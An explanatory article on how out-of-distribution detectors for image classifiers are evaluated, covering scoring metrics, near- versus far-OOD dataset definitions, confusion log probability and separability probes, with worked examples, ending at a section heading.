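# Near and far test datasets for out-of-distribution detectors, and the effect of auxiliary training data on their comparison

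## How an out-of-distribution detector is tested

Out-of-distribution detection is the machine learning task of recognising inputs that differ in kind from a model's training data. Researchers mostly study it with image classifiers. They train a classifier on one dataset, mix images from a second dataset into its test images, and measure how well a detector picks out the added ones. The result depends heavily on the second dataset. For a classifier trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles, photographs of house numbers are a very different test from photographs of unfamiliar animals. The result also depends on any extra training data, because some methods train the model on a large additional collection of images as examples of what to reject.

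### The task

A classifier has a fixed list of classes and assigns every input to one of them, even an input that belongs to none. A network trained on handwritten digits will label a photograph of a shoe as some digit. This is dangerous when a diagnostic system misjudges an unknown disease, or when driving software meets an unknown scene and should hand control to a human (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024, *Out-of-Distribution Detection*). The network's confidence is a poor guide to whether an input belongs to any of its classes. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) reports that a classifier trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% when fed random noise.

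In-distribution (ID) data come from the distribution the model learned from, which in image classification means the same classes. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data are what a detector should flag. In these benchmarks, they are usually images of classes absent from training. If the training classes include airplanes and birds but no apples, a new photograph of a bird is ID and a photograph of an apple is OOD.

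Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no formal definition of OOD data in earlier work and proposed one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for comparing detectors. Roughly, a distribution is OOD if nearly all of its probability lies where the ID distribution has almost none. They take the probability over images and labels together, so a photograph of a car is OOD for an animal classifier because that image with the label "car" never occurs in the ID distribution.

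Detecting a classifier's mistakes is a separate problem from detecting out-of-distribution (OOD) images. If a network trained on cats and dogs labels a cat as a dog, the image is still in-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel studied both problems with the same score, but a detector that finds misclassified cats and dogs may not be good at finding OOD images, such as apples.

### Scores and thresholds

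A detector computes an OOD score $S(x)$ for each input $x$. A higher score means that the input is more likely OOD. The user picks a threshold $\lambda$ and flags every input with $S(x) \ge \lambda$ as OOD. Lowering the threshold flags more of the OOD inputs, but also more in-distribution inputs by mistake.

The standard baseline detector, from Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP). The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number $z_i$ per class, and the softmax function converts these numbers into probabilities that sum to one:

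$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

MSP takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign of OOD data. Suppose a network with three classes produces the raw numbers 4, 1 and 0 for one image and 2, 1 and 0 for another. The top probabilities are about 94% and 67%. Subtracting each from one gives OOD scores of 0.06 and 0.33, so the second image is more suspect. Papers often use the negative of the top probability instead, which puts the images in the same order. The method uses only the classifier's existing output, so it needs no extra training.

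The exponential in the formula also helps explain the 91% on noise. It turns small differences between the raw numbers into large differences between probabilities, so the softmax rarely spreads probability evenly, whatever the input. MSP can still work because detection requires only a difference between the two groups of inputs. For example, 91% is low if real digits usually get 99%.

### Measuring performance

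The most common measure of a detector is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which summarizes performance across all thresholds rather than at a single one. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at each threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random ID input. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 100%, and guessing gives 50%.

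For example, suppose four ID inputs have scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, and four OOD inputs have scores of 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Pairing each OOD input with each ID input gives 4 × 4 = 16 pairs. The OOD inputs at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher than all four ID inputs, which gives eight correctly ordered pairs. Those at 0.4 and 0.5 each score higher than three ID inputs, which adds six. The AUROC is therefore 14/16, or 87.5%.

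FPR95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, is measured at a single threshold, set low enough to catch 95% of OOD inputs. It is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged at that threshold, so lower is better. With only four OOD inputs, reaching 95% means catching all four, so the threshold has to drop to 0.4. The ID input at 0.6 is then wrongly flagged, and FPR95 is one in four, or 25%.

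Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 90% for MSP on the MNIST classifier and its noise images. Although the network's confidence was high on noise, it was usually higher on digits.

### Rare OOD inputs

Neither AUROC nor FPR95 depends on how common OOD inputs are. Suppose the example had five copies of each ID input, giving 20 ID inputs and the same four OOD inputs. AUROC would still be 87.5%, with 70 of 80 pairs in the right order, and FPR95 would still be 25%, with 5 of 20 ID inputs raising a false alarm. But a person who has to check every alarm would be much worse off. At the threshold of 0.4, the detector would raise nine alarms, five of them false, compared with five alarms, one of them false, in the original example.

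This change affects the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). Precision is the share of flagged inputs that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD inputs that are flagged. A common way to estimate the area is to go down the ranking from the highest score and average the precision at each OOD input. In the balanced example, the precisions are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/5, which average 88.8%. With the ID inputs copied, they are 1/1, 2/2, 3/8 and 4/9, and the average falls to 70.5%.

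| Test mix | AUROC | FPR95 | AUPR | AUPR of a random detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 OOD, 4 ID | 87.5% | 25% | 88.8% | about 50% |
| 4 OOD, 20 ID | 87.5% | 25% | 70.5% | about 17% |

A random detector's AUPR is roughly the share of OOD inputs in the mix, so an AUPR means little without that share. In *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) used one OOD image for every five ID images throughout, as in the lower row of the table. For a classifier trained on the image collection CIFAR-10 and tested with OOD images from the related collection CIFAR-100, MSP had an AUROC of 87.9%, an FPR95 of 43.5% and an AUPR of 55.8%.

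That AUROC is almost the same as in the worked example, but the AUPR is about 15 points lower. The base rate is the same, so it cannot explain the gap. AUPR depends on where the errors fall in the ranking, and a few ID images at the very top lower precision more than the same number of misordered pairs further down. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, simulated three detectors with an identical AUROC of 84.68%. Their AUPR, with OOD as the class to find, ranged from 63.94% to 88.19%.

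### Which class counts as positive

The meanings of "true positive" and "false positive" depend on which class is treated as positive. The definitions above treat OOD inputs as positive, as do Hendrycks and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues. Other papers treat ID inputs as positive. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that both conventions are widely used and that some papers do not state which one they follow.

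AUROC is the same whichever class is treated as positive, because reversing the labels and the scores together leaves every pair in the same order. AUPR changes, so many papers report both AUPR-Out, with OOD inputs as positive, and AUPR-In, with ID inputs as positive. FPR95 takes on a different meaning. With ID as the positive class, it is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID inputs. In the worked example, the detector would have to accept all four ID inputs, including the one at 0.6, so it would also accept the OOD inputs at 0.4 and 0.5. FPR95 would be 50% instead of 25%, for the same detector and the same scores.

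Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, used the ID-positive version. They trained one of their networks on CIFAR-10 and tested it with cropped photographs from LSUN, a collection of scenes. With MSP, 39.3% of the LSUN images passed as ID. Hendrycks and colleagues reported 38.7% for MSP with the same two collections, but their figure is the share of CIFAR-10 images that raised a false alarm, so the similarity of the two figures is not evidence of a close replication.

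The two versions also set the threshold differently. A threshold set to catch 95% of OOD inputs depends on their scores, so it changes with each OOD test dataset. The same threshold can be used for all of them if it is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, because that requires only ID scores. A deployed system has to set its threshold this way, since the OOD inputs it will receive aren't known in advance.

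A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many OOD inputs at a given threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector by Liang and colleagues that refines MSP by rescaling the raw outputs and slightly perturbing the image. On a network trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 97.89% with LSUN and 89.90% with SVHN, a collection of house-number digits. At a single threshold that flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images, it missed 11.40% of the LSUN images and 50.92% of the SVHN images.

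### Two ways an image can be new

An image can differ from the training data through semantic shift, a change in what it shows, or covariate shift, a change in how it looks while its class stays the same. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats these as two independent axes. A bicycle shown to a classifier with no bicycle class is an example of semantic shift. For covariate shift, *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and deployed at night, where brightness and contrast differ.

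Most OOD benchmarks test for semantic shift. Zhang and colleagues hold that a blurry photograph of a dog is still ID, because a dog classifier should still call it a dog, and that a detector is wrong to flag it. But *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* points out that a classifier may do worse at night even on familiar classes, so a warning would be useful. Benchmark designers have to choose between these views before they can label an image ID or OOD, and the same detector may score well under one choice and badly under the other.

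Test data rarely contains only one kind of shift. When researchers take OOD images from a different dataset, the classes change, and often the framing, sharpness and colours change too.

### The datasets

Most of these tests use a small group of public image datasets. In the usual notation "A against B", A is the classifier's training dataset and B is the source of the OOD images.

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Its ten classes are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in the same format, divided among 100 classes, including beavers, orchids, clocks and skyscrapers. *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes both as labelled subsets of a much larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images.

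80 Million Tiny Images is a dataset of 32 × 32 pixel pictures, gathered automatically from internet search engines using nouns from the lexical database WordNet. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* gives its size as 79.3 million images. MIT took it offline in 2020 because, as The Next Web (2020) reported, it contained derogatory categories and offensive images. By then Hendrycks and colleagues had used it for outlier exposure, their method of training a detector with extra images as examples to reject.

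The two CIFAR datasets thus share a source and a format. They have no classes in common, but many of their classes are similar. For example, CIFAR-10 has dogs, and CIFAR-100 has wolves and foxes. Krizhevsky notes that neither "automobile" nor "truck" in CIFAR-10 includes pickup trucks, which have their own class in CIFAR-100. A detector tested with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution dataset is therefore supposed to accept a large truck and flag a pickup.

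SVHN (Street View House Numbers) consists of 32 × 32 pixel images of digits, cropped from photographs of house numbers. Its ten classes are the digits 0 to 9. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, a machine-learning software library, lists more than 600,000 images, including 26,032 test images.

Tiny ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It has 200 classes, with 100,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each 64 × 64 pixels. Like the CIFAR datasets, it mainly shows objects and animals.

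LSUN and Places365 contain mostly images of places. For *LSUN*, Yu, Seff and colleagues (2015) collected around one million labelled images for each of 10 scene categories and 20 object categories. People labelled a small part of the images, and a trained network labelled much of the rest. OOD tests typically use the 10,000 test images from the ten scene categories. Places365 has about 1.8 million training photographs in 365 scene categories, drawn from the Places database of Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, which holds 10 million scene photographs.

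Textures, also called the Describable Textures Dataset, is much smaller. *Describing Textures in the Wild* (2013) introduced it with 5,640 images from the web. Each image is filled with a surface pattern and labelled with one or more of 47 adjectives.

The images in these collections come in different sizes, but a network trained on CIFAR takes 32 × 32 pixel images. Liang and colleagues therefore made two test sets each from LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, one by cropping a small random patch from each image and one by shrinking the whole image. A cropped patch may show only a piece of wall, while a shrunken image shows the whole room. On their CIFAR-10 network, MSP misclassified 39.3% of the cropped LSUN images and 33.6% of the shrunken ones as in-distribution, so the name of a dataset does not fully specify the test.

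## What near and far mean, and how the distance is measured

Researchers call OOD data near when it closely resembles the ID data and far when it plainly differs. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, most would call a photograph of a wolf near and a house number far. They agree less about how to judge this: some go by what the images depict, some by how they look, and some by how often detectors fail on them. The same dataset can be near by one criterion and far by another.

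### Meaning and appearance

*Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Winkens, Bunel and colleagues, 2020) calls OOD data near when they are "meaningfully similar" to the ID data, and far when the two are unrelated. Winkens and colleagues think near-OOD detection matters more in practice, because a system that detects diseases will often encounter patients with unusual combinations of diseases, which are near OOD, and less often images from a completely broken sensor, which are far OOD. Their definition fits most people's intuition, but it doesn't specify how similar data must be to count as near.

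The first version of the *OpenOOD* benchmark (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes near from far by the kind of shift. Its near-OOD datasets have only semantic shift, and its far-OOD datasets have obvious covariate shift as well. CIFAR-100 is near to CIFAR-10 because it has new classes in the same style of photograph, while Textures is far because its images also look different. *Near OOD Detection for Vision-Language Prompt Learning with Contrastive Logit Score* (2024) makes the same distinction in terms of domains, with near-OOD images coming from the training set's domain and far-OOD images from another.

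MNIST is a hard case for these definitions. Yang and colleagues count FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, as near to MNIST because the two have a similar background style, but as far from CIFAR-10. These labels are based on how the images look, since a shirt is no closer in meaning to a handwritten 7 than to a truck. If near means similar in meaning, FashionMNIST should be far from both datasets.

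*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2022) separates similarity in appearance from similarity in meaning. Near-OOD images look like the training data but differ in meaning, and far-OOD images differ in both. Images that look different but keep their meaning are "shifted". This handles FashionMNIST more cleanly, but it treats an image's meaning as either matching a training class or not. A wolf and a teapot are then equally new to a dog classifier, and only their appearance can make one nearer.

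At least one paper uses the terms the other way round. In their paper on the detection method *FlowCon*, Aathreya and Canavan (2024) define near-OOD as covariate shift and far-OOD as semantic shift. They describe testing a CIFAR-100 classifier on CIFAR-10 images as covariate shift with no semantic shift, which is a mistake because the two datasets have no classes in common.

### Difficulty as the definition

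Zhang and colleagues treat near and far in OpenOOD v1.5 as equivalent to hard and easy. For the two CIFAR datasets, they still sorted the test sets by content, with images of particular objects in the near group and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. For ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class version of ImageNet, they put the OOD datasets on which detectors did worse in the near group. They did this because ImageNet's classes are too numerous and diverse for the meaning of the labels to give a clear boundary. A photograph of almost any object will be fairly close to one of the classes.

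The near group for ImageNet consists of SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other ImageNet categories, and NINCO, with 5,879 hand-selected images. The far group consists of Textures, iNaturalist (photographs of living things), and OpenImage-O (a varied selection from the Open Images collection).

This procedure makes "near is harder" true by definition for ImageNet, at least for the detectors that Zhang and colleagues looked at, so a lower score on the near group there is not evidence that resemblance makes detection difficult. For CIFAR, the groups were based on content, so the claim could still be false.

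The ImageNet grouping does imply one testable prediction, that the same datasets will be hard in other people's experiments. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested ten detectors on an ImageNet classifier, and all ten had a lower AUROC on SSB-hard and on NINCO than on any of the three far datasets. The margin was sometimes small. MSP, for example, had 80.2% on NINCO and 82.5% on Textures. The test was not fully independent, because the paper used OpenOOD's code for the detectors.

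Sorting by difficulty and sorting by meaning give different groups. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, lists iNaturalist and OpenImage-O as near to ImageNet because of their meaning. Yang and colleagues had also left both out of their far group, along with two other datasets, Species and ImageNet-O. If those four were the near group of the first OpenOOD, it shares no dataset with the near group of v1.5, and a "near-OOD score on ImageNet" can refer to entirely different images. The grouping by difficulty is still used, for example in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

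One way to avoid the circularity is to measure distance before running any detector. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) does this with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It computes four distances between datasets from CLIP's internal features and uses them to cluster the OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups. SVHN is mid for the CIFAR datasets and far for Tiny ImageNet. For three of the distances, the order of the datasets was largely the same across three versions of CLIP, but for the fourth, which compares images with text, it changed from version to version. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) also has three grades, near, far and "farther", for detectors that locate objects within a picture. It uses both CLIP and lists of similar categories.

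### Which shifts should count

Ahmed and Courville (2019), in *Detecting semantic anomalies*, object to the usual tests for a more basic reason. They argue that OOD detection makes sense only for semantic shift, and only once someone has specified the task. Their argument has four premises:

1. A deployed classifier should keep working when irrelevant factors change, such as the camera or the image compression.
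2. It should raise an alarm when a relevant factor changes, such as the identity of the object.
3. The task determines which factors are relevant.
4. Tests that take OOD images from a different dataset change many factors at once, and most of them are irrelevant to the task.

A detector can therefore do well on such a test by reacting to changes its users would want it to ignore. For example, it could separate CIFAR-10 from images of house numbers using simple image statistics, without detecting that the objects are new.

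The third premise is the least obvious. Ahmed and Courville give the example of a kitchen with a bed in the middle. A system that classifies scenes should treat this as unusual, but a system that recognises objects should just recognise the bed. If its confidence fell because beds rarely stand in kitchens, it would be relying on context, a bias that developers usually try to remove. Other cases fall between old and new classes. For example, a classifier trained on lions and tigers should divide its confidence equally between them when given a picture of a liger, a cross between the two. Such cases are hard to collect, so Ahmed and Courville concentrate on wholly new categories.

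They have practical uses in mind. For example, an app that identifies wildlife from photographs should refer an unknown species to an expert, even if that species looks much like the known ones.

Ahmed and Courville recommend tests that keep the data source fixed. Researchers remove one class from CIFAR-10, train on the other nine, and check whether the detector flags the missing class. They repeat this for every class so the result doesn't depend on which one was removed. To test finer distinctions, Ahmed and Courville propose small groups of ImageNet classes, including 12 kinds of hound, 9 kinds of snake and 6 kinds of spider.

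Winkens and colleagues disagree with the first premise. They argue that either an unfamiliar object or an unfamiliar imaging condition, such as new lighting or a new camera position, can make an image OOD, depending on the application. They want a network's features to remain sensitive to both.

An experiment by Long and colleagues helps to show when a detector should flag a change of appearance. They used DomainNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in six visual styles, and trained classifiers on 300 of those kinds in five styles before testing them on the sixth. Accuracy fell only from 70.8% to 61.7% when the new style was clip art, but from 69.4% to 14.5% when it was Quickdraw, a set of rough sketches. Flagging most of the clip art would be a nuisance, but flagging the sketches would be very useful, even though the classes are the same. MSP roughly followed this pattern,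 with an AUROC for picking out the new style of 53.0% for clip art and 80.4% for Quickdraw.

Ahmed and Courville could reply that the solution is a classifier that classifies sketches correctly. That would be better, but until someone builds one, users need the detector to flag sketches. Ahmed and Courville's argument is more convincing as a rule for testing how well a detector finds new classes than as a rule for everything a detector should flag.

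### Near and far classes in the same dataset

Even with an agreed definition, a single label may not fit a whole dataset. CIFAR-100 includes leopards, which look like the cats and dogs of CIFAR-10, but also oranges and oak trees, which look like nothing in CIFAR-10. Yang et al. and Zhang et al. call CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 a near-OOD test, Winkens et al. call it "Near & Far OOD", and Aathreya and Canavan call it mixed.

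Winkens and colleagues proposed the confusion log probability (CLP) to measure how close OOD classes are to ID classes. It measures how often a classifier mistakes OOD images for ID classes even after training on both. They also considered two earlier measures. Openness compares the number of classes in training and testing but ignores whether the classes look alike. Pixel-by-pixel comparison picks out only near-identical images.

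The calculation has four steps:

1. Combine the ID and OOD datasets, keep all their class labels, and train several classifiers on the combined data.
2. Give each classifier a set of OOD test images and average the classifiers' probabilities for each image.
3. For each image, add up the probabilities of the ID classes.
4. Average these sums over all the images and take the logarithm.

In symbols, let $\hat p_j(k \mid x)$ be the probability that classifier $j$ gives to class $k$ for image $x$. The average over $N$ classifiers is

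$$c_k(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \hat p_j(k \mid x)$$

and the CLP of a set of OOD test images $D$, with respect to the ID classes $C_{\text{in}}$, is

$$\text{CLP}(D) = \log\left(\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\;\sum_{k \in C_{\text{in}}} c_k(x)\right)$$

A value near zero means that the classifiers almost always mistake the OOD images for ID classes, and a large negative value means that they almost never do. The set $D$ can be a whole dataset or a single class.

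Suppose the ID classes are cat and dog, and $D$ contains two photographs of leopards. For the first photograph, the averaged probabilities are 0.15 for cat and 0.05 for dog, which add up to 0.20. For the second, they add up to 0.04. The mean of the two sums is 0.12, and its natural logarithm, the CLP, is about −2.1. If two photographs of oranges had sums of 0.002 and 0.004, the mean would be 0.003 and the CLP about −5.8.

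Winkens and colleagues trained five standard ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, Places365 and random noise combined, a total of 486 classes. They used several networks because averaging their probabilities tends to make them better calibrated, meaning they match the true frequency of errors more closely.

The table gives their results for common pairs. Each range runs from the farthest OOD class to the nearest one. The last column shows the nearest class's CLP converted back into a probability.

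| Pair | CLP range | Probability of ID classes, nearest OOD class |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | −7.4 to −0.8 | 45% |
| CIFAR-10 against Places365 | −13.1 to −4.0 | 1.8% |
| CIFAR-10 against SVHN | −12.1 to −7.6 | 0.05% |
| CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | −4.5 to −2.6 | 7.4% |
| CIFAR-100 against Places365 | −12.1 to −4.4 | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-100 against SVHN | −8.6 to −6.4 | 0.2% |

The classes in CIFAR-100 vary widely in their distance from CIFAR-10. Leopard has a CLP of −1.93, or about 15%, and oak tree has −5.34, or about 0.5%. The nearest class in Places365, which Winkens and colleagues call a far dataset, is closer to CIFAR-10 than oak tree is. When Winkens and colleagues grouped all the classes by how often the networks confused them, orange and apple ended up closer to the house numbers than to the rest of CIFAR-100.

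Winkens and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and measured detection AUROC separately for each CIFAR-100 class. Classes with a higher CLP were generally harder to detect. With ordinary training, AUROC fell below 50% for some of the classes most similar to CIFAR-10, meaning the detector tended to rate their images as more normal than CIFAR-10 images.

Adding contrastive training, which teaches a network to tell individual images apart as well as classes, raised AUROC by 18 points for images with a CLP between −5 and 0, and by less for images farther away. The ordinary network had classified one photograph of a willow tree as a frog and given it a lower out-of-distribution score than practically every CIFAR-10 test image. After contrastive training, the photograph scored higher than 75% of them. Pickup trucks and buses remained among the worst errors, because the network still classified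 them as automobiles and trucks.

### What the CLP leaves out

The CLP is asymmetric, so swapping the ID and OOD datasets changes it. In the published confusion matrix, the networks gave CIFAR-100 images an average 8.9% probability of belonging to CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 images a 1.5% probability of belonging to CIFAR-100. As whole-dataset CLPs, these are about −2.4 and −4.2. By this measure, the pair is nearer when CIFAR-10 is the ID dataset, yet Winkens and colleagues reserve the plain label "near" for the pair with CIFAR-100 as ID. Their labels reflect the range across classes, which an average can hide because one class at 45% contributes as much to it as ninety classes at 0.5%.

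There is also no natural cut-off between near and far. Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry (2022), in *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection*, dropped the minus sign and set the cut-off at 6.5. They call a pair far if its whole range lies above 6.5, near if it lies below, and "near & far" if it spans 6.5. They chose the number by hand to separate their datasets.

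Under this rule, CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 is near (range 3.53 to 4.80), and CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 is both near and far (4.94 to 7.74). Winkens and colleagues gave the opposite labels. CIFAR-10 against SVHN (6.27 to 7.25) should also be both near and far, but Keshtmand and colleagues treat it as far. MNIST against FashionMNIST (7.15 to 7.26) is far, but Yang and colleagues call it near.

The two CIFAR labels were probably swapped because Keshtmand and colleagues used the whole OOD dataset and computed one value for each ID class, without adding up the ID classes. If a model spreads the same total probability over 100 ID classes instead of 10, each class gets a tenth as much, and the logarithm falls by 2.3. CIFAR-100 therefore looks farther from everything when it is the ID dataset. They also used three smaller networks instead of five. A cut-off from one paper can't be applied to the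 values in the other.

The CLP also requires labelled OOD images for training, so nobody can calculate it for the unknown inputs that a deployed system will receive. It is imprecise for the farthest datasets, too. The networks classified SVHN, Places365 and noise almost perfectly, so the order of these three depends on tiny probabilities. Winkens and colleagues say that this order is only as reliable as the networks' calibration.

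A CLP also doesn't show why two datasets are easy or hard to separate. If all the OOD images came from a different camera, the networks could learn to recognise the camera, and the CLP would be low even for very similar animals. A high CLP could mean that the OOD classes resemble the ID classes, or that the OOD set contains images of ID classes by mistake.

### The differences a classifier learns

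The CLP measures the similarity of two datasets using networks trained on both, but a real detector has to work with a classifier trained only on the ID data. Long and colleagues argue that such a classifier learns only the differences between its own classes, which limits what any detector built on it can find.

They begin with a simple case in which each ID class is a round cloud of points, with its centre at $\mu_i$, and the classifier is linear. They define the semantic difference space as all the directions in which the class centres differ:

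$$\mathcal{S} = \operatorname{span}\{\mu_1 - \mu_2, \ldots, \mu_{k-1} - \mu_k\}$$

The directions perpendicular to these make up the covariate space. For example, if cats and dogs appear in front of the same backgrounds, the background belongs to the covariate space. Long and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, training reduces the classifier's weights in the covariate space to zero. If an OOD class differs from an ID class only in the covariate space, the classifier gives the same outputs for both, and no detector that uses those outputs can separate them.

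They checked this with artificial data in four dimensions. The four ID classes had their centres at (±2, ±2, 2, 2), so they differed only in the first two coordinates. One OOD class had its centre at (2, 2, −2, −2), which is 5.7 away from the ID class at (2, 2, 2, 2), but only in the covariate space. The AUROC of MSP for this class was 50.5%, which is chance. Another OOD class, at (0, 2, 2, 2), was only 2 away from the same ID class, but in a direction that the classifier used, and MSP detected it better, with an AUROC of 78.4%.

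Real image classifiers aren't linear, and Long and colleagues extend the proof to them only with restrictive assumptions, such as independent inputs. They call the result a conceptual extension. Their experiments with dog images are better evidence. They trained one network to recognise 100 of ImageNet's 126 dog breeds separately, and another with the same 100 merged into a single class, "dog", alongside 99 classes of other things. Both networks then had to distinguish the 100 breeds used in training from the remaining 26.

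With the merged class, all 15 detection methods had an AUROC between 50% and 53%. With separate breeds, they had between 59% and 77%. The test images were the same, and only the training task had changed. An unseen breed is near-OOD for a classifier of breeds. A classifier with a single dog class is right to call it a dog, so the breed arguably isn't OOD for that classifier. This supports Ahmed and Courville's premise that the task determines which changes matter, and it means that nearness depends on the task as well as on the two sets of images.

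The breed classifier was also better at flagging things that weren't dogs. With MSP, its AUROC was 95.2%, compared with 81.1% for the network with the merged class. Long and colleagues think detectors do so well on far-OOD tests because objects with no breed features are easy to distinguish from dogs.

### The separability probe

Long and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much a trained classifier's features could reveal about an OOD dataset. They freeze the classifier and use half of the OOD images, with an equal number of ID images, to train a linear probe on its features. The probe is a single layer that learns to tell the two groups apart. Its AUROC is the dataset's separability:

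$$S = P\big(f(\phi(x_{\text{OOD}})) > f(\phi(x_{\text{ID}}))\big)$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the frozen features and $f$ for the probe. Unlike an ordinary detector, the probe trains on examples of the OOD data. If the probe does badly, the features contain little that a linear method could use. If the probe does well and the detectors don't, better detectors may be possible.

The table compares the probe with the best of the ten detectors, using ImageNet-1K as the ID dataset. The last three datasets contain ImageNet's own classes as artistic renditions (ImageNet-R), corrupted copies (ImageNet-C) and newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2).

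| OOD dataset | Separability | Best detector's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | 96.8% | 77.2% |
| NINCO | 93.6% | 85.2% |
| OpenImage-O | 97.1% | 93.8% |
| Textures | 99.3% | 97.5% |
| iNaturalist | 99.8% | 97.9% |
| ImageNet-R | 96.4% | 88.5% |
| ImageNet-C | 98.7% | 86.2% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 66.5% | 58.9% |

SSB-hard and OpenImage-O are almost equally separable from ImageNet, but the best detector does 17 points worse on SSB-hard. The classifier's features distinguish most SSB-hard images from ImageNet, but existing detectors fail to use the difference. SSB-hard, which Zhang and colleagues place in their near group, is therefore hard for detectors without being especially close to ImageNet in the classifier's features. Long and colleagues consider it a good target for research for this reason, while they regard Textures and iNaturalist as nearly solved.

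Two datasets can be highly separable even if they contain the same classes. Among the datasets in the table with familiar or object classes, ImageNet-C has the second-highest separability, at 98.7%, even though corrupting a picture of a dog doesn't change its class. The probe can use any difference between two datasets, including ones that users would want a detector to ignore.

The probe and the CLP measure different things. The CLP requires training new networks on both datasets with all their class labels. The probe uses an existing classifier and requires only labels showing which images are OOD. Long and colleagues report that one run takes about ten minutes on a single graphics processor. The probe's result applies to that classifier, and another network could give a different one.

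### Generated near-OOD images

Mukhoti and colleagues complain that near and far have no model-independent measure. They define near-OOD images as similar in appearance but different in meaning, and they generate images to fit this definition instead of measuring existing datasets.

They use a generative adversarial network (GAN), a pair of networks in which one makes images while the other tries to tell them from real ones. They add two terms to the loss that the image-making network minimises:

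$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{near}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{GAN}} + \lambda_p\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPIPS}} - \lambda_s\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MI}}$$

LPIPS measures how different two images look by comparing their features in a pretrained network. Keeping it low makes the generated images resemble the training images. Mutual information (MI) measures how much a group of classifiers disagree about an image. It is the entropy (uncertainty) of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their separate predictions. If one classifier assigns all its probability to cat and another assigns all of it to dog, the averaged prediction has high entropy but the separate predictions have none, so MI is high. If both split their probability equally between cat and dog, MI is zero. Mukhoti and colleagues treat high disagreement as a sign that the image belongs to none of the known classes.

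They trained GANs with several values of $\lambda_s$ and kept only images with a moderate MI, between 0.2 and 0.6 for CIFAR-10, because images below this range may show ordinary ID classes and images above it may be too dissimilar. They then checked that the CIFAR-10 results matched the definition. A group of classifiers mostly failed to recover the class each image started from. By a standard measure of distance between sets of images, the generated images were slightly closer to CIFAR-10 than CIFAR-100 is, and much closer than SVHN is.

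The generated images were harder to detect than the usual test images. Mukhoti and colleagues tested four vision transformers, a type of large image network, trained on ImageNet, and used the entropy of the prediction as the score. AUROC ranged from 84.9% to 91.4% with ImageNet-O as the OOD dataset, and from 77.0% to 84.7% with the generated images. The four networks ranked in the same order on both. From this and similar results, Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that a separate OOD dataset may be unnecessary for comparing detectors.

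As with the ImageNet groups in OpenOOD v1.5, low scores on this test are partly a result of how it was made. The upper limit on MI removes the images on which classifiers disagree most, which are probably also among the easiest to flag.

Many of the images are also jumbles of patches from an ImageNet class, arranged so that no object is recognisable. Mukhoti and colleagues accept this and argue that a test image needn't show a real object if it has the right kinds of similarity. Such images may be enough for ranking detectors, but they are less helpful for Ahmed and Courville's wildlife app, which has to detect that an ordinary-looking bird belongs to a species it wasn't trained on.

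## Which dataset pairs are used, and why

Most researchers take OOD images from an existing dataset instead of generating them. Many of the usual pairs come from two papers published in 2016 and 2017. Other researchers copied the papers' approach and often reused their image files.

### The first pairs

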